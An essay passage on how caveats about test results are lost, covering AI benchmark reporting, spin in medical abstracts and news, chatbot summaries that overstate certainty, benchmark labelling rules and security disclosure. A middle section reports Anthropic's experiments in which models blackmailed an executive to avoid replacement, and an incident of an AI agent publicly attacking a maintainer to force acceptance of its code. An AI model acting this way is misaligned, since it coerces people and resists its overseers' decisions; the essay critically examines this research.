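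This pattern doesn't prove that companies pick only the tests on which their models do well, because image models and programming models need different benchmarks, and new abilities need new ones. But the developers also helped make 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results, and OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. Developers described the same test in different ways. Only 53.7% of the announcements that used LiveCodeBench, a programming test, presented it as one. Others listed it under reasoning, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

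Public criticism of a benchmark did little to reduce its use. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it reviewed in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert knowledge, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the year's mentions of the test in announcements came after that review. SWE-bench Verified was the seventh most popular benchmark of 2025, and the fourth most popular among closed models, months before OpenAI abandoned it.

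None of the 231 benchmarks measured safety or bias. This doesn't mean that the companies skipped safety tests, because Baack and colleagues looked only at announcements, and developers usually put such results in model cards. But someone who reads only the announcement learns how well a model does at mathematics and nothing about what it refuses to do, and may assume from the good scores that the model is also safe.

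Safety results in the more technical documents can also depend on what a company chooses to emphasise. After releasing GPT-4, OpenAI tested whether the model helped people with five stages of making a biological weapon. Chan reports that experts did better with the model at all five stages and students at three. Adding the stages together would have given a statistically significant effect. OpenAI instead treated them as five separate tests, applied a correction that made the standard for significance five times as strict, and reported no significant effect. Such a correction prevents false alarms when researchers test several unrelated ideas, but Chan objects that the stages were parts of one task. OpenAI's figures were accurate, but a reader who saw only "no significant effect" would not have known that the conclusion depended on treating the stages as separate tests.

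## How caveats are lost between report and reader

Most people who hear about a test result never read the report. They read an abstract, a news story or a chatbot's summary, which may leave out the conditions attached to the result. Medical researchers have measured these omissions by comparing papers with press releases, news stories and machine summaries of the same work.

### Abstracts

In medical research, *spin* is reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify, whether or not anyone meant to mislead. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example from a breast cancer trial. The trial found no statistically significant difference in how long two treatments held back the disease (p = 0.43). The conclusion in the abstract was that "Treatment A was at least as effective as comparator B". In a version without spin, the conclusion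 is that treatment A "was not more effective". Failing to find a difference doesn't show that the treatments are equally good, so the original wording is too strong.

Yun and colleagues cite a 2010 study that found spin in about 60% of abstracts for trials whose main result was not statistically significant. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (2026) found spin in 25 of 71 trials of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer.

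In a randomised experiment, Isabelle Boutron and colleagues tested whether spin affects expert readers (*Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, 2014). They took 30 abstracts of cancer trials with spin and wrote a version of each without it, within 25 words of the original length, then randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read an abstract with or without spin. On a scale from 0 to 10, those who read spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial (95% interval 0.07 to 1.35). This effect is small, and the interval only just excludes zero. The same readers rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous, so they may have noticed a problem and still come away with a better opinion of the treatment.

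Even researchers who study spin can misreport a result. *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* (2026) cites Boutron's experiment as showing that readers of spin rated the methods more rigorous, when the experiment found that they rated them less rigorous.

### Press releases and news stories

Spin in an abstract usually reaches the news. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* followed 41 trials from abstract to news story. Of the 17 abstracts with spin, 16 led to press releases and news items with the same spin. Only three of the 24 abstracts without spin led to press releases that added it, and the news then repeated it.

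In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the original papers and with 668 news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated only if it went beyond the paper. For example, if a paper reported that wine drinkers had higher cancer rates, the statement "drinking wine increases cancer risk" would count as exaggerated.

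| Type of exaggeration | Press releases | News stories, if the release exaggerated | News stories, if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause inferred from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from animal or laboratory studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added some exaggeration, but much of what people blame on them was already in university press releases. The study is observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news; some findings may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate.

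Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that cautious press releases get less news coverage, though press officers may fear that they do. News outlets covered 57% of the releases with exaggerated causal claims and 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They covered 69% of the releases that included a caveat about a causal claim and 51% of those without one, although few releases had such a caveat.

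Publicity about the problem may have reduced overstatement in press releases. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that 28% of press releases overstated causal claims in 2014 and 13% did in 2015, after Sumner's paper came out. The samples were small enough that this drop could be due to chance, and the drop in overstatement in news stories was not statistically significant.

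*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams et al., 2019) reports a randomised trial of more cautious press releases. When a release's headline matched the strength of the evidence, about 60% of news headlines did too, compared with about a third otherwise. When a release included a separate sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect, only about one news story in five included it. Press offices did not always use their assigned wording, and the differences were much smaller when the researchers compared the groups as randomised.

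AI companies usually write both the technical report and the announcement, so they have more control over what the public is told than a scientist whose university drafts the press release. Even so, journalists soon dropped the word "experimental" when they reported Meta's leaderboard rating for Llama 4.

### Machine summaries

Readers now often get their summary of a report from a chatbot. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. It checked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: dropping the limits on who it applies to, moving from past to present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

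One of the papers concluded that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were also taking metformin or basal insulin. A summary generated by LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The summary left out the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo, and added a claim about safety.

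Overall, the odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the models' summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts themselves, though the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. For 100 full medical articles, the odds were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). But those experts were writing for other doctors, and a marketing department might have drawn broad conclusions more often.

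Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies raised the odds of a broad conclusion by about 90%, and the researchers don't know why.

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, calls Peters and Chin-Yee's study careful but advises some scepticism about its conclusions. Their definition of overgeneralising is wide enough to include changing "did not increase" to "does not increase", which is harmless if the finding holds generally. They checked only whether the broader conclusions went beyond the original, not whether they were true. Yet Utrecht University's press release about the study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, stated that models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. A reader could easily take this to mean that the conclusions were false. The 73% also came from the worst combination of model and prompt.

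Spin in a text can also influence the models that summarise it. Yun and colleagues gave Boutron's 30 pairs of cancer abstracts to 22 models, and spin raised every model's rating of the treatment by more than the 0.71 points it had added to clinicians' ratings. This was true even of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which correctly identified whether an abstract contained spin 97% of the time when asked. When the models rewrote the abstracts in plain language, the spin carried over. Three models that rated these rewrites scored the treatment 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original had contained spin.

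A model that can read only the abstract misses the more cautious discussion later in the paper. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a model rated the main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. The study used one model and a small set of journals.

### Newer models

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 397 single-sentence scientific findings. Each model rewrote the findings as a newspaper would report them, and another model judged whether each new sentence expressed more or less certainty than the original.

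| Model | More certain | Less certain | Any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 69.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 46.1% |

Gemini and Claude raised the stated certainty of findings more often than they lowered it, while GPT-5.4 did the reverse. By the same measure, human journalists changed the certainty of 23.9% of the findings, but they wrote their stories for real publications, so the comparison is rough. People also agreed only weakly about which of two sentences was more certain. The makers of all three models have since released stronger ones, so the rates may have changed.

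Repeated rewriting can add to the problem. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% became more certain after one round and 40% after five. Sentences about scientific findings, by contrast, changed mostly in the first round. Depending on the subject, an AI-written article based on an AI-written summary may therefore overstate certainty more than either step would alone.

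More specific instructions help somewhat. Belem and colleagues told five models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty. This lowered the share of news rewrites that changed the level of certainty from 64.3% to 41.9%, and the remaining changes raised it about as often as they lowered it. In *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a test on medical text, Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the uncertainty in 43% of the uncertain statements it kept in its summaries. A more careful prompt raised this to 63%. Most of the losses turned a possible diagnosis into a definite one. Naming what to preserve may work better than a general request for accuracy, though the studies used different models and measures.

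### The blackmail experiments

Leaving out a test's conditions can also make an AI product look more dangerous than the evidence shows. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments in which models in a fictional company used blackmail.

In the main experiment, a model ran the email system at a company called Summit Bridge, with instructions to promote American interests. It read that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was about to replace it with a model that had different goals, and that he was having an affair. The emails implied that colleagues had failed to change his mind, that nobody senior could be reached in time, and that his likely successors agreed with him, so blackmail appeared to be the model's only way to protect its goal.

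Anthropic ran this scenario 100 times on each of 16 models. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, and more than half of the models did so in at least 79%. Four models did so in 15% or fewer. Llama 4 Maverick never did so with the original prompt, but did in 12% of runs after the researchers added a little to it.

The researchers had repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. The 96% blackmail rate therefore measures how often a scenario designed to produce blackmail did so with Claude Opus 4. A 95% interval would run from about 90% to 98%, but that covers only chance variation between runs of the same scenario, not how often a real company would put a model in such a position. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone.

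Anthropic put the main caveat in its report's opening highlights: "We have not seen evidence of agentic misalignment in real deployments." Later, the report explains that the models' choices were limited and that models normally preferred ethical options when they had them. But the first chart shows only five models, all with rates of 79% or more. The models with low rates appear in a fuller chart further down.

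News outlets kept different parts of this:

| Outlet | What the headline or story kept | What it lost or changed |
|---|---|---|
| PYMNTS | "if Cornered", in the headline | The headline doesn't mention that the tests were simulations, but the text does |
| Fortune | Anthropic's statement that it had forced models to choose between failure and harm | This was in the body of the story |
| OODA Loop | The absence of evidence from real deployments, in the text | The headline refers only to "a Bigger Agentic AI Risk" |
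| The Jerusalem Post | The "simulated corporate environment" | The 96% became a share of scenarios |

The Jerusalem Post's story appeared in May 2026, almost a year after the report. It described misconduct in "as many as 96% of tested scenarios", but the figure was the share of runs of a single scenario. Readers would have known that the company was simulated but could have thought that a model misbehaved in nearly every scenario tested. The story also reported that other companies' models behaved worse when they concluded that a situation was real, a result Anthropic had reported only for Claude Opus 4. Four stories can't represent all the coverage, but these four were better at conveying that the tests were simulated than at explaining what the percentage measured.

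### Was the set-up too artificial?

Some critics objected to the experiments themselves. In the essay *the void* (2025), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that an earlier version of the blackmail test, in Claude 4's system card, gave the model a contrived story and then treated the model's part in it as evidence of its character. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) criticised research on AI scheming more broadly for relying on anecdotes and attributing human traits to models too readily. The criticism about anecdotes applies less to the blackmail study, because Anthropic ran each scenario 100 times and included control conditions. But phrases in the report such as "deliberate strategic reasoning" do make it easy for readers to think of the model as a scheming employee.

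Anthropic acknowledged part of the criticism. The prompts put the affair and the planned replacement close together, which may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright's rule that a gun shown on stage should eventually be fired. The model may have used the affair because the story seemed to require it.

Anthropic argued in its defence that it was looking for early warnings, and that simulations let researchers find dangerous behaviour before anyone gets hurt. It also asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test, in 500 further runs. The model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested. One would expect the opposite if the model blackmailed only because the scenario was obviously fictional.

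This is useful but inconclusive evidence against that explanation. The researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, and its written reasoning may not reflect what drove its behaviour, as Anthropic cautioned. The result also doesn't address the objection that a real employer would usually leave a model other options. The experiments are good evidence that these models could resort to blackmail under pressure, but not of how often they would do so at work.

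*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up study by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), describes a real incident that resembles the experiments. A volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected code from an AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The 2025 warning was worth giving, even though the 96% was never a forecast. The study also notes that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, so the old figure shouldn't be applied to newer Claude models. Its opening summary describes its new test cases as "not real-world incidents", and Lynch and colleagues warn that 20 runs per model are too few to rank models.

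### Do disclaimers work?

Even when a caveat reaches readers, it must still change what they believe. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news stories*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) showed 900 patients and carers real news stories about drugs, either as published or rewritten without spin, and asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how likely the drug was to benefit patients. The rewritten stories lowered the average rating from 7.5 to 5.8 for laboratory and animal studies, from 7.6 to 5.8 for early trials in people, and from 7.2 to 4.9 for later randomised trials.

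Boutron and colleagues added cautions to the rewritten stories but also changed the headlines and removed misleading claims, so the cautions alone may have had little effect. For laboratory and animal studies, the standard caution was that less than 1% of such drugs win approval. An average rating of 5.8 still seems very high for such a drug, even though the scale was not a percentage. Most participants were women over 50 from an online patient community, and other readers might react differently.

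Bott and colleagues (2019) tested caveats more directly in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*. Readers recognised the added caution and found the stories no less interesting, so a company has little reason to fear that a one-sentence caveat will bore its audience.

Standard disclaimers have a worse record. In the United States, sellers of dietary supplements who make certain health claims must add that the Food and Drug Administration has not evaluated those claims. Kesselheim and colleagues reviewed the research in 2015 and concluded that these disclaimers do not reliably communicate their intended message. The same words appear on well-studied and untested products, so they can't help a buyer tell the two apart. A note in an AI report that "results may not reflect real-world performance" has the same weakness. It is much less informative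 than a specific statement such as "We did not test the filters that customers use."

Readers often keep relying on a claim after it has been corrected. In experiments published in 1994, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one stated that the cupboard had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. The false information had less influence when the correction also supplied another cause. A company that withdraws a pass rate from a mock model should therefore publish the real product's result at the same time, if it can, so that readers can replace the old number.

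Chatbots may miss corrections. The University of Sheffield's *New research suggests ChatGPT ignores article retractions and errors* describes a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT to assess the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 answers mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers got relatively high scores.

### Where to put a caveat

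A caveat is least likely to be lost when it is part of the main claim, starting with the abstract or announcement. When an abstract had no spin, later writers mostly kept to its claims. In Adams's trial, news headlines followed cautious press release headlines far more often than news stories repeated a separate caveat. A warning in the methods or limitations section reaches only people who go back to the report, as the bixonimania papers showed.

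A specific fact probably survives rewriting better than a cautious verb, since one small change turns "may be safe" into "is safe". The company with the customer-service assistant could write, "In March, our live assistant refused 116 of 120 harmful requests written by our engineers." Someone who shortens this to "refused 116 of 120 harmful requests" loses the date and the source of the requests but keeps the size of the test. If the company instead wrote "96.7% safe" and listed the conditions at the end, the shortened version would keep none of them.

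A machine summary can change any wording, as the dulaglutide example shows, so readers also need a way to find the original. *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) proposes that AI tools that summarise research should report how much they have removed and how easily a reader could recover it. For test results, putting a link to the exact run beside the number would let readers check what the summary left out.

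## Labelling rules in science and computer benchmarking

Medical researchers and computer makers dealt with misleading results long before AI companies did, and both wrote rules for how results should be reported. The medical rules mostly cover what a paper must contain, while the computer industry's rules also specify which word must appear beside a number.

### A checklist for medical trials

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist for papers about randomised trials, first published in 1996 and last updated in 2025. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* quotes the principle behind it: "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done". Authors must describe who could take part and where the trial took place. The discussion section must cover the trial's limitations, including possible bias, imprecision and generalisability (how far the findings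 apply to other patients and settings).

CONSORT also includes a diagram of how many people entered the trial, dropped out and were included in the analysis. A similar diagram for an AI test would make missing answers obvious, as when ARC Prize tested o3 at its high setting and got only 37 of 100 answers back.

The CONSORT checklist seems to help somewhat. In 2012 Lucy Turner and colleagues combined 50 evaluations covering more than 16,000 trials. Papers in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete on 25 of 27 items than papers in other journals, but the difference was statistically significant for only five. Many of the evaluations were weak, and careful authors may prefer journals that endorse CONSORT, so the checklist may not explain all of the difference. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* still refers to "overwhelming evidence" that the quality of reporting is not optimal.

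### Recording the plan in advance

*Preregistration* helps expose results that researchers left out of a paper, which a checklist can't do. Before collecting data, researchers file a dated public plan that states what they will measure and which result matters most. Readers can later compare the plan with the paper and see which planned measurements are missing. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish new trials that weren't registered in advance.

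Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) reviewed large heart disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, when researchers did not register their trials, 17 found a significant benefit on the main measure. Of the 25 published later, all registered, only two did. Other things had also changed, such as the standard treatments that new drugs were compared with, but a drop this large suggests that researchers in the earlier trials chose their main result after seeing the data.

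Registration works only if someone checks the published report against the registered plan. Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with their original plans. All five journals endorsed the CONSORT reporting guidelines, yet 58 of the trials had discrepancies serious enough for the team to write to the journal. The journals published only 23 of those letters.

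Preregistration would help in the earlier example, where a company runs four safety tests and publishes only the one its product passed. If the company had registered all four, a buyer would know to ask about the other three. But preregistration is easier to fake for AI tests than for medical trials, which take years and need patients. An engineer can run an AI test in an afternoon, look at the score and then register the plan. Preregistration is therefore more convincing when the data can't exist yet, as when OpenAI registered its hypotheses about forecasting GPT-5.4's behaviour after release.

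### Mice in the title

Some medical journals require authors to state in a paper's title that the research was done in animals. Mice do not naturally develop Alzheimer's disease, and nearly all drugs that seemed safe and effective in animals have failed in patients, so readers need to know whether a promising result came from mice. Triunfol and Gouveia (2021), in *What’s not in the news headlines or titles of Alzheimer disease articles?*, examined 623 papers on Alzheimer's research in mice and found that 218 did not mention mice in their titles.

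When a paper's title mentioned mice, 46.2% of news headlines (398 of 862) also mentioned them or used a similar word, such as "rodents" or "animal", compared with 10.4% (70 of 673) when the title didn't.

Most of this gap came from one website, ALZFORUM, which lists new papers under their original titles. Without headlines that copied the title word for word, the figures were 19.9% and 13.6%. The remaining gap was statistically significant, but the 70 headlines in the second group covered just 18 papers, so the evidence is weaker than the number of headlines suggests. Journalists who wrote their own headlines usually did not mention mice, whatever the paper's title was. The copied headlines do show that a label in the title survives automatic copying, which a warning in the discussion section would not.

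Authors may have a reason to leave mice out of their titles. Among papers that received news coverage, those without mice in the title averaged 3.9 stories, compared with 3.0 for those that mentioned mice. The papers without mice in the title also received about twice as many tweets. However, the two groups may have differed in other ways, and Sumner and colleagues found little sign that caveats in press releases reduced coverage.

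Triunfol and Gouveia also checked the guidelines of 156 journals and found eight that required the species in the title. Of the 34 papers from those journals that made the news, 11 (32%) left it out anyway, compared with 37% in the other journals. The sample is too small to rule out some effect from the requirement, but the journals were clearly not enforcing it.

### MLPerf and the word "unverified"

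MLPerf is a set of speed tests for the computers that train and run AI models. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs the tests and owns the name. In the closed division, every company runs a model equivalent to the same reference model, so the scores mainly compare computer systems. In the open division, companies may change the model.

Each entry also has an availability category. "Available" systems are ones customers can already buy or rent, "preview" systems must become available by a later round, and "RDI" covers research, development and internal systems. If LMArena had used these categories, Meta's 1417 rating for a chat version that nobody could download would probably have gone under RDI.

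A committee reviews the entries before publication. According to MLCommons, it includes a representative of each company that submitted results, so competitors can examine one another's work.

Anyone can also run an MLPerf test without submitting the result for review. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require the word "unverified" next to every such score, as well as the sentence "Result not verified by MLCommons Association," which can go in a footnote. The footnote must be legible, and if it accompanies an image, it must be separate text. Anyone who compares an unverified score with a verified one must add that the two may come from different methods.

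MLCommons can require this wording because it owns the trademark and lets others use the name only to report scores accurately. Anyone can report a violation. The company responsible has three business days to take the material down after MLCommons notifies it. MLCommons can also publicly name the violator, ban it from submitting results or permanently mark its results as non-compliant. The guidelines list these penalties but don't record how often MLCommons has used them.

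### SPEC and the word "estimated"

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which publishes widely used tests of processor speed, has a rule that would also suit AI evaluation harnesses. Its software prints a score in official units even if the tester has broken some of SPEC's requirements, so SPEC warns that a printed value is "not necessarily a Compliant Result" and makes the tester responsible for checking that the result complies before publishing it.

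SPEC treats any score that doesn't comply with all of its rules as an estimate, whether it came from an accurate simulation, a whiteboard calculation, a guess, or a normal test that missed one requirement. This spares SPEC from arguing with companies about how good their simulations are. But a test that almost complied gets the same label as a guess, so SPEC encourages companies to explain where each estimate came from.

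SPEC's current processor rules require the word "estimated" or "est." beside each estimated number, and a footnote is not enough. In a graph, the word must be plainly visible. SPEC's example of what not to do is a three-metre poster with the label in tiny light grey type on a dark grey background.

Academic researchers often can't meet all of SPEC's rules, because they may be testing a prototype or a simulated chip. SPEC suggests they write "(nc)", for non-compliant, after the result. It also requires each table, diagram and abstract to make this status clear on its own, because people often copy them without the rest of the paper. An evaluation harness could print a similar mark after every pass rate from a mock model.

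SPEC also counts a result as full only if customers can obtain every part of the tested system, normally within three months. The result applies only to that system. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to mark o3's 25% on FrontierMath as an estimate, because customers apparently never got that version with that much computing power.

SPEC has no independent auditors and assumes that testers are honest, but it gives their competitors a way to check the results. If a company publishes a score without calling it an estimate, any SPEC member can request the complete result files. The company has ten working days to supply them, and their contents then become public. In SPEC's example, Company A promotes a score of 1,000, and the files show that it used 50 chips. Company B can then advertise that its own machine scored 999 with 25 chips.

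Companies sometimes report their own mistakes. SPEC's *Non-Compliant Results History* includes results from 2002 that IBM and Compaq voluntarily declared non-compliant. But SPEC does not guarantee that scores published elsewhere follow the rules.

### The Intel results

In February 2024 SPEC added a warning to more than 2,600 published results for Intel processors, according to TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results*. SPEC had ruled that Intel's compiler, which turns source code into instructions for a processor, used advance knowledge of the benchmark's code and data to speed up one test in a way that would help few other programs.

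The effect on the overall score was fairly small. SPEC's integer score is the geometric mean of ten tests, which is the tenth root of their product:

overall score = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r₁₀)^(1/10)

If a shortcut makes one test 50% faster, the overall score rises by a factor of 1.5^(1/10), or about 4%. Doubling the speed of that test would raise the score by about 7%. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* put the actual gain at a single-digit percentage, which could still decide a close comparison between two servers.

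SPEC's warning was much less prominent than the label it requires for estimates. SPEC (2023) lists an integer score of 42.8 for a Dell server tested in March 2023. Nothing beside the score indicates a problem. The warning is further down, under "Compiler Notes", so someone who copies the score into a spreadsheet will probably omit the warning.

The warning also came late. By then, the server's score had been public for most of a year, and Intel had removed the shortcut from a newer version of the compiler. TechRadar's headline also overstated the correction. SPEC kept the old results "for historical reference", without calling them invalid, and refused to publish new ones that used the shortcut.

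SPEC's 2026 rules give a detailed definition of a "benchmark special", a method tuned so narrowly to a SPEC test that it doesn't reasonably apply to real programs. A company can defend a method by showing that it speeds up part of an independently written, real-world program by more than 1.75%, based on the median of ten runs with and without it. An AI company could similarly show that whatever raised its model's refusal score also made the model refuse more harmful requests from outside the benchmark.

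### Why some labels last

The MLPerf and SPEC labels are mandatory, one word long and placed next to the number, and the organisation that owns the benchmark's name can punish anyone who omits them. The rule about naming the species in a title shares the first three features but lacks this enforcement, and it had little visible effect in the eight journals. This suggests that enforcement matters a great deal, though journal articles and computer advertisements differ in many other ways.

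Companies and journalists use the labels. A Dell article about its servers includes MLCommons' required sentence in a footnote. ServeTheHome's *The Case for Compilers* calls its own SPEC scores "estimates only" and cites SPEC's rules as the reason. By contrast, the limitations statement that CONSORT requires can take up a whole paragraph, so a journalist has to decide which part to keep.

Readers can misunderstand a label even when an article includes it. AIwire (2025) reported that "in an unverified submission" an Nvidia system had generated nearly 900,000 tokens per second, and added that no other system had come close. The article included the required word "unverified", which MLCommons uses for results that nobody submitted for review. A reader who didn't know this could easily have mistaken the figure for an ordinary competition entry.

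### Where AI safety tests differ

Many AI safety benchmarks have no owner who polices the use of their names. Their creators publish the questions for anyone to download, and few have the staff or legal power to control how others use them. A company can run half of a bias test, change the instructions and still publish the score under the test's name. Nobody owns general terms like "refusal rate" or "jailbreak success rate" either, so a company can apply them to almost any test.

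AI testers also lack an agreed definition of a valid run. SPEC supplies the programs and inputs, checks the outputs against expected answers, and requires testers to report either the median of three runs or the slower of two. In a safety test, the scaffold, token limit, filters and grader can all change the score, and testers may have good reasons to choose different settings. CAISI, for example, had good reason to run GLM-5.2 without added filters. Until someone defines compliance, a harness can't mark a run on a real model as "non-compliant", though it can reliably mark a run on its own mock model as "no model tested".

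Even a compliant result would show only that the testers followed the rules. A SPEC score directly measures speed on particular programs, while a refusal score is indirect evidence about harm. A server also keeps the same parts after it is tested, but an AI provider can change its product the next day.

AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots, is an exception because MLCommons owns its name and runs the official test. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* distinguish that test from a set of demonstration prompts and two practice tests. Only official results may appear in public, and anyone who quotes a grade must name the language, the benchmark version and the system tested. Companies may use the other results internally if they state clearly that the results are unofficial and which test produced them.

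This is stricter than the MLPerf rule, which allows unverified results if they carry a label. It should keep demonstration results out of advertisements, but it also forbids independent researchers from publishing a poor practice result for a product whose maker advertises a good official grade. MLCommons may have little power to stop them, since US trademark law generally allows people to use a name to refer truthfully to the thing it names. For safety tests, a mandatory "unofficial" label would warn readers without discouraging independent testing.

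## Disclosure in security research

Security researchers distinguish three claims: that a program has a flaw, that someone has written an *exploit* (working code that takes advantage of the flaw), and that attackers are using the flaw against real systems, or "in the wild". Researchers often support the second claim with a *proof of concept*, code written to demonstrate the problem. They keep the claims separate because a flaw can exist without anyone knowing how to use it, and criminals may ignore a flaw even if anyone could use it.

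The distinction matters more now that AI models can quickly write plausible accounts of flaws. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) treats finding a flaw, writing a proof of concept, reproducing the result and fixing the program as separate abilities. A model that is good at finding flaws may be poor at the other three, and maintainers still have to work out whether a reported flaw is dangerous.

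The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a flaw must have an official identifier, reliable evidence that attackers have used it and a clear remedy to be listed. A public proof of concept, security research or scanning for vulnerable computers does not count as evidence of use, but a failed attack can, even one on a decoy computer. An entry shows that someone tried to use the flaw, but not that anyone was harmed. The lack of an entry is weaker evidence that nobody has tried, because CISA may not know about the attacks or may have no remedy to recommend.

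### Severity and risk

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10. The *base score* covers the flaw's own characteristics, such as how much damage it could do and whether an attacker needs a password. Other parts of the system cover current threats and the organisation that uses the software. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes only base scores, and NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". A flaw scored 6.5 on a public website that criminals are attacking may be more urgent than one scored 9.8 on a computer with no network connection.

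People use the base score as a risk rating anyway. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) cites research that found this was common in companies. Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, tested how well the score predicts attacks by comparing NVD's list with the security company Symantec's records of flaws used in real attacks:

| Base score | Flaws in NVD | Flaws seen in attacks | Approximate share |
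|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or above | 7,026 | 612 | 9% |
| 6 to under 9 | 20,858 | 393 | 2% |
| Under 6 | 21,715 | 272 | 1% |

Attackers had used the highest-scoring flaws about seven times as often as the lowest-scoring ones, so the score carries some information. But more than 90% of the highest-scoring flaws did not appear in the attack records, and about half of the flaws that did appear scored below 9. After controlling for other characteristics of the flaws, Allodi and Massacci estimated that choosing what to fix by score alone would reduce risk by only 3%. Also considering whether a proof of concept existed or criminals were selling an exploit could raise the reduction to as much as 60%.

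A public proof of concept was, by itself, weak evidence that attackers had used a flaw. Attackers had used about 4% of the flaws that had public demonstration code but no exploit in the criminal toolkits the researchers examined, compared with 76% of the flaws that had exploits in those toolkits. These data are old, and Symantec's products would have missed some attacks aimed at a single victim. More recently, CISA's *BOD 22-01* reported that attackers had used less than 4% of known flaws.

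CISA also found that attackers had used half of those flaws within two days of disclosure. A company that waited for a flaw to appear in the catalogue would often act too late, so it still needs severity scores for new flaws and can use the catalogue for its backlog.

The latest version of CVSS prevents some of the confusion by labelling each score to show what the scorer considered. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), from FIRST, which owns CVSS, calls a score based only on the flaw itself "CVSS-B". It adds a T if the scorer also considered current threats and an E if they considered the user's own environment. Without these letters, a reader couldn't tell whether the scorer had considered either, because the formula fills in default values for anything left out and still produces a complete score.

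### What a security certificate covers

The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of computer products, require a more detailed statement of scope. Each certificate applies to a *target of evaluation*, a named version of a product in a stated configuration. A document called the security target lists the security functions that evaluators examined and the conditions under which the product is supposed to provide them.

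Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate in October 2002. The certificate covered three editions of the system with the Service Pack 3 update and one additional fix. The evaluation followed requirements from the US National Security Agency. These requirements assumed that users were a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and that any other computer communicating with the system was under the same management and followed the same security rules. They were not intended for protection against determined, well-funded attackers.

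An ordinary office computer connected to the internet therefore did not meet the certificate's assumptions. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread over the internet to many computers running Windows 2000 and Windows XP. This did not contradict the certificate, but it would have surprised a buyer who took "certified" to mean "safe on the internet".

Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw the month before. Installing the fix made a computer safer, but strictly speaking, the computer was no longer in the configuration that the evaluators had examined. AI providers face the same problem when they fix a filter after a safety test.

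The certificate was at level 4 out of 7. A higher level means that evaluators examined the product more thoroughly, but it doesn't remove the assumptions.

### The EICAR file

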